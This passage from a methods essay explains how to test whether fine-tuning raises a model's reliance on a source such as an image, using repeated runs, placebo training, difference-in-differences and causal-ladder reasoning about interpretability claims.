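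Chen and colleagues also proved a limit on what repeated runs can establish. Suppose that fine-tuning changes the model no more than repeating the run does, so that any of the $k$ runs or the base model could equally well be the odd one out. The chance that the base model differs from every run more than any two runs differ from each other is then at most

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

With four runs, this argument gives a p-value no lower than 0.2, however large the effect is. At least 19 runs are needed to reach 0.05. Chen and colleagues later trained 20, and all of them were farther from the base model than from each other. Stronger assumptions, such as normally distributed variation, would allow stronger conclusions from fewer runs, but four runs are too few to check those assumptions.

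They also had to withdraw a finding that one training method changed the links more with additional steps. The pattern depended on which types of GPU had run the base and tuned models, and it disappeared when they used one type throughout. Both models in a reliance experiment should therefore run on the same hardware and software.

### Placebo training

Even if every training run increases reliance, the content of the training data may not be responsible. Almost any further training can teach a model the expected answer format, shorten its answers or make it more confident. A placebo fine-tune tests for this by keeping the number of steps, learning rate and answer format the same but using data irrelevant to the source, such as questions that need no picture.

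Placebo runs also make a small number of seeds more useful. If a team trains four models on the real data and four on placebo data, and the kind of data makes no difference, the probability that the two groups' results don't overlap is at most 1 in 35. Chen and colleagues prove this for their distance measure, and the same counting applies to reliance. Suppose the real runs increase the picture's effect by 14, 18, 21 and 23 points, and the placebo runs change it by −1, 2, 3 and 6. These results would be better evidence about the training data than any number of test items could provide for a single pair of models.

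For reinforcement learning, random rewards can serve as the placebo. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that rewarding correct answers cut the share of answers that ignored the requested format from 24% to 2.5%, while random rewards had no such effect. So the improvement came from rewarding correct answers, not merely from more training.

Removing the source from the training data is a stricter control than using irrelevant data, and it tests whether training with the source caused the increased reliance. In Ye and colleagues' experiment with geometry problems, training on grey canvases instead of diagrams already produced about half of the total increase in reliance on diagrams. Comparing the tuned model with the base model can therefore show that reliance increased, but a team that attributes the increase to diagrams in the training data has to compare it with the grey-canvas model.

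### Checks on the test itself

Training might make a model more sensitive to everything in its input. The team can test for this by also replacing a source that should not have become more important, such as a fact in the system prompt that other questions depend on. If the picture's effect rises from 15 to 35 points and the system prompt's effect rises from 10 to 12, general sensitivity explains little of the picture's increase. If the system prompt's effect rises from 10 to 30, general sensitivity may explain all of it.

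A caption that repeats what the picture contains would be a poor second source. A model that relies more on the picture may rely less on the caption, so the two effects would not be independent. Subtracting the second source's change from the picture's change also brings back the problem of scale, because it assumes that both effects would have changed by the same amount without any specific change in reliance. Economists make a similar assumption, called parallel trends, when they use difference-in-differences to study policies. *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (2020) explains that this assumption may hold for a quantity but not for its logarithm, or the reverse.

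Fine-tuning could also make a model easier to confuse, so that an unusual replacement picture lowers its accuracy more than before, even if the model takes no more information from the picture. To avoid mistaking this for increased reliance, the team can swap in a picture that implies a specific wrong answer. If the tuned model's accuracy falls from 75% to 40% because it follows the new picture, most of the new errors should match that picture. The team can compute the difference-in-differences for the share of answers that match the replacement, as well as for accuracy.

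When a test detects no change in reliance, that result is weak evidence unless the test can detect a change the team knows is there. To check this, the team can train a model to rely on the source, for example by using documents full of invented facts, so that the model can answer only from the document. The test should find a large increase in reliance. The team can also train a second model on documents shuffled between questions, so that they never help, and the test should find no increase. Chen and colleagues found that one version of their measurement, which used prompts from the training task, could not detect even supervised fine-tuning, whose effect was large on ordinary text. They therefore drew no conclusion from that version about the other kinds of training.

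Finally, a model may have learned to use the source only on questions that resemble its training data. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) trained four versions of Qwen3.5-4B to answer questions from images. On held-out questions of the kind each version had trained on, accuracy rose by 17 to 27 points. Part of that gain might come from adapting to the format, so the researchers also tested questions from datasets the models had never encountered. The base model scored 40.9% on these questions, and the trained versions scored 48.6% to 58.4%. This is good evidence that the training carried over, but the test only measured accuracy with the images present. To show that reliance on the images carried over, the researchers would have to replace the images in the new questions too.

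### Matching the claim to the evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort evidence about the inside of models with the help of Judea Pearl's causal ladder. It has three rungs:

| Rung | Kind of evidence | Example for the picture of holes |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Quantities observed together | Models that attend more to the picture count better |
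| Intervention | The average effect of a deliberate change | Replacing pictures changes 35% of answers |
| Counterfactual | What would have happened in one particular case | With six holes in this picture, the model would have answered "six" |

Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. Typically, papers used a probe result to claim that a model "encodes" something, or a patching result to claim that they had found "the" circuit. Language models did most of the classification, with some human checking. The researchers attribute the pattern more to unsettled terminology than to unreliable findings.

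Fine-tuning is an intervention on the model's parameters, so comparing attention before and after it can show that training raised attention to the picture, provided that enough runs agree and placebo runs do not show the same rise. The usual inference from attention to reliance goes wrong because this comparison does not intervene on the picture. As evidence about reliance, it remains on the lowest rung of the ladder. The difference-in-differences intervenes on both the training and the source, so it can support a claim about how training changes the source's effect.

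Joshi and colleagues think counterfactual claims require a model of everything that must be held fixed in the individual case. This seems stricter than necessary when an experiment only replaces a source. If a model always picks its most probable token, a researcher can rerun the same item with only the picture changed and observe what the answer would have been. The requirement matters more for claims about components, because patching one can create a combination of internal states that no input would produce.

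A change inside the model can also be reproducible without explaining the model's behaviour. Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning reliably altered the links they measured, but their preregistered causal test did not support the idea that the new links mattered specifically to the tuned model. They therefore claimed that the structure had changed, but not that the mechanism had. Huang makes finer distinctions, ranging from correlation and decodable information, through intervention effects and specific contributions, to a full mechanistic role.

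Attention measurements are most useful at the start of such a study, because they take much less compute than patching every head. A team can rank heads by how much their attention to the picture changed on identical text, then patch the top 20 on new items and compare the effects with those of patching 20 random heads from the same layers. The random heads also help the team estimate what the ranking misses, such as heads whose value vectors changed but whose attention stayed the same.

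| Observation | Claim it supports | Claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| On identical text, attention to the source is higher in one tuned model than in the base model | This model attends more to the source, and the heads that changed most are good candidates for intervention | The model relies more on the source |
| Attention rises in every real training run and in no placebo run | This kind of training raises attention to the source | The extra attention affects the answers |
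| Attention to the source has not changed | Other parts of the model are better places to look for a change | Reliance has not changed |
| A probe recovers the source's content more accurately after training | The content is easier to recover from those vectors | The model uses it |
| Replacing the source changes the tuned model's answers | The tuned model relies on the source for these items | Training increased that reliance |
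| The difference-in-differences is clearly above zero for one tuned model | This model relies more on the source than the base model does, for these items, this replacement and this scale | The same training would usually have this effect |
| The interval for the difference-in-differences includes zero | Any increase is probably no larger than the top of the interval | Reliance stayed the same |
| The increase appears in repeated runs but not in placebo runs or for a second source, and answers follow the swapped source | The content of the training increased reliance on this source | The shift in attention caused the increase |
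| Restoring the base model's attention patterns removes part of the increase | The tuned model needs the attention shift for that part | Attention is the only thing that changed |
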